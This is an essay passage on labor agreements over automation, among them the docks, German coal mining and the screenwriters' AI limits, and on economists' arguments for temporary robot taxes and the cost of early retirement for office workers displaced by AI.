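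In 2008 the union confirmed the employers' right to automate terminals, and its members got the work of maintaining the machines, according to a letter from the Pacific Maritime Association (2019), which represents the employers. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the association's *Contract Highlights*. These workers still control jobs that are hard to replace or move.

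Longshoremen on the East and Gulf coasts, who belong to a different union, have resisted automation more. They struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raises pay by 62 percent. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and requires employers to add union jobs when they add semi-automated cranes.

Screenwriters took a third approach. The contract that ended their 148-day strike in 2023 restricted AI without banning it. AI could not count as a writer, studios could not make writers use it, and studios had to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television shows.

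Some of these contracts promise workers employment until retirement, and the cost ends when those workers leave. Others require a minimum crew or writing staff, which preserves positions that young people can fill later, but the employer has to keep paying for those positions even if nobody needs the work.

| Agreement | What employers could do | What current workers got | What it meant for new workers |
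|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific ports, 1960 | Use machines and smaller crews | No layoffs, early retirement, a floor under pay | Little hiring into the protected group, and no share of the fund |
| German coal, 2007 | Close the mines by 2018 | No compulsory layoffs during the phase-out, an allowance from age 50 underground | No hiring, fewer apprenticeships |
| Pacific port clerks, 2002 | Use scanners, cameras and satellite positioning | Work until retirement | Fewer clerks in future |
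| Screenwriters, 2023 | Use AI within limits | Control over whether they use it, protection of credit | Minimum staffing keeps some positions open |
| East and Gulf ports, 2025 | Use semi-automated equipment with extra staff | Higher pay, a ban on full automation | Staffing rules keep some positions open |

### The case for a temporary tax

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) reach a similar idea by asking how a government should respond as robots get steadily cheaper. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work when they are young and can't switch later. A tax on robots leaves more routine work for people to do, which raises routine workers' pay. The government would rather help those workers directly, but its income tax can't treat a routine worker differently from anyone else who earns the same amount.

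The tax also makes the economy less productive, so it is worthwhile only while there are routine workers who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. Young people can foresee automation and choose other work. Guerreiro and his coauthors therefore find it best to tax robots until the present routine workers retire. The best tax is a few percent of a robot's price in the first decade and less after that.

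*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) argues for slowing automation for reasons that don't depend on a preference for equality. Displaced workers take time to find new jobs and can't borrow much while they look. Suppose a firm spends money on automation now and expects most of the savings in ten years. Its former bookkeeper loses pay immediately, when she has a mortgage and few savings. She would give up a lot of future income to have some of it now, but the firm doesn't take this into account. Slower automation leaves workers with more income in the years when they most need it. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the best policy would raise welfare by 4 percent, and that slowing automation would be worthwhile even if the government also provided generous social insurance.

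Lehr and Restrepo (2022) argue more generally in *Optimal Gradualism* that when people need time to adjust, the same change does less harm if it happens gradually. They derive formulas for temporary taxes on technology or trade, and apply them to the automation of routine jobs, Chinese imports and Colombia's opening to trade in 1990. The tax should be temporary because it helps by giving people time to adjust, and it has an economic cost for as long as it lasts.

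All three arguments and Levy Yeyati's model of adoption speed support a slower pace than the market would produce. None of them shows that adoption should be as slow as retirement. If workers can move to other jobs in five years, a government has little reason to wait 30.

A small tax would also hardly slow AI adoption. Suppose a firm will replace its clerks once the software is cheap enough, and the price of the software falls by 10 percent a year. A 5 percent tax would delay the switch by five or six months, or by less than a month if the price halved every year. A ten-year delay at the 10 percent rate would take a tax of nearly 190 percent. So the small tax in the robot model is mainly a way to support routine workers' pay. A government that wanted to slow adoption to the pace of retirement would need a much larger tax or a rule limiting adoption.

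AI may also invalidate the assumption that makes the robot tax temporary. In that model, the problem ends when today's routine workers retire, because young people move into work that robots can't do. If AI keeps learning to do new kinds of work, a young person who chooses law over bookkeeping may find there are fewer legal jobs 15 years later. Each cohort could then include people who chose their occupation before AI learned to do it, and there would be no obvious date to end the tax.

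### What it would cost for office workers

Early retirement can absorb much faster losses than normal retirement. If the million-worker occupation loses half its jobs in five years, and again nobody moves by choice, employers could stop hiring and retire the oldest 100,000 workers each year. By the fifth year they would be retiring people at 50, the same age as the German miners, and no one younger would have to leave.

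Suppose each early retiree on a $60,000 salary received $45,000 a year until 65, which is about what typical workers in Jacobs's survey wanted for leaving a job. The payments would total about $170 billion. Cutting 500,000 jobs would save employers $30 billion a year in wages, so the payments would use up five to six years of those savings, or more after the cost of the AI. This is expensive, but possible if the savings last. Voluntary moves would make it cheaper.

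Employers may not keep the savings, though. If insurers compete by cutting premiums, customers get most of the gain and the insurers have little left to pay former clerks. On the Pacific docks, every shipping line paid the same charge per ton, so no line could undercut another by refusing to pay. A similar fund for office workers would probably need an industry-wide charge. The bills in Congress that would tax technology companies could raise money for such a fund, but they would not limit layoffs.

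### Who could bargain for it

Only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the share is even lower in finance and professional services, where many jobs are highly exposed to AI. Besides their union, the longshoremen had one contract for the whole coast, employers who bargained together, and a list of who was entitled to work. Bookkeepers work for thousands of separate firms, and nobody keeps a list of them.

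Government offices are a more promising place to start. About a third of American public employees belong to unions, and a city's permit office has no competitor that can take its work by automating faster. Without a new law, an agency could promise its current clerks work until retirement and shrink as they left. But a later government with a budget deficit might break that promise.

Where there are no unions, governments could set the terms, as they did for coal. But German miners worked for one company in two states and had a union that took part in the negotiations, and office workers have no equivalent.

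### Rivals who do not slow down

Dockworkers' bargaining power depended on whether ships could use another port. Kagan found that Dutch unions accepted faster work and more modest pay because ships could deliver cargo for Germany through Antwerp, Hamburg or Le Havre instead. In Genoa, the local government and union refused container cranes for years, and the port lost business to its rivals. On the Pacific coast, the union's agreements covered ports from San Diego to Vancouver, so shippers could not switch to a cheaper one.

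A new firm can also avoid an agreement that binds old ones. Rotterdam's first big container terminal refused to hire anyone from the city's pool of dockworkers, arguing that its work was new. It trained its own staff and signed a separate contract with them. The old terminals kept shrinking, and in 1977 the government agreed to help pay for guaranteed wages and early retirement only after their workers went on strike. A start-up that uses AI to process insurance claims could hire almost no clerks and take customers from an insurer that had promised to keep its clerks.

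Office work is also easier to move than cargo. In the 1980s a Japanese shipping line wrote a program that let clerks in Tokyo enter most of the data that union clerks in Los Angeles had been entering. An arbitrator stopped the transfer because the union's contract protected the Los Angeles jobs. Most office workers have no such contract, and a firm in another country would have no reason to follow one.

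Competition with China matters less here, because a limit on layoffs would not stop a laboratory from training a better model. It would raise costs for American firms that want to replace workers with AI, which matters most for those that sell abroad. Hospitals, schools and local governments would face much less competitive pressure.

### Closing the door behind incumbents

Attrition hurt young people through the frozen register on the docks and the missing apprenticeships in the Ruhr. American employers are already hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and a rule against layoffs would give them another reason to do so.

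Unions and politicians may prefer such a rule anyway, because the people it benefits already have jobs, belong to unions and vote more than the young. B men, unlike people who are never hired, could see that the cargo they moved paid for a fund they could not use.

An agreement could reserve some jobs for beginners, but employers would then have to retire current workers earlier or pay them more to leave, which raises the cost. Minimum staffing rules avoid this problem by keeping positions open, but they reduce the benefit of automation and give rival firms a larger advantage. The slow decline of farming worked well for young people only where other work was growing, and no contract in one industry can create that growth.

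### When a strike no longer stops the work

Port employers paid for their workers' cooperation because the union could stop trade. The 1960 agreement limited that power by letting employers withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, roughly its daily income, if longshoremen stopped work in breach of the contract.

Longshoremen kept their bargaining power, at least at first, as the docks mechanized. Kagan reports that a large container ship could cost $50,000 a day to run in the late 1980s, and a dockside crane about $5 million to buy. A few workers could idle all of this equipment by striking. Employers with so much money tied up were unwilling to risk that, which helps explain why pay rose even as the number of workers fell.

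AI is different if it can do the work without the people who used to do it. Suppose an insurer's software handles 70% of claims and its clerks handle the rest. A strike delays only the clerks' share, and managers can try running some of those claims through the software. If a person must approve every claim, a few dozen people could still halt the business, as crane operators could. The strikers' leverage depends on whether the remaining human step is essential and hard to do without them. American law already lets employers permanently replace workers who strike over pay, and software could make replacing them quicker.

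Screenwriters had leverage in 2023 because studios needed scripts that AI could not write well enough. If studios could get acceptable scripts without screenwriters, a strike would hurt the studios little, and the contract's limits on AI would be much harder to keep at renewal.

Some AI researchers think the same loss of leverage could affect politics as a whole. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and taxes. If AI replaced much of that work, institutions would have less need to respond to what people want. This prediction concerns an economy far more automated than today's. People who can't strike can still vote, and German miners kept political influence long after their coal became unprofitable.

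Workers have the most bargaining power before AI can do their jobs. The ILWU made its agreement in 1960, almost a decade before containers transformed the Pacific ports, when employers still needed its permission to change how men loaded a ship. But workers are least likely to organize then, because most still have their jobs and few have seen anyone replaced.
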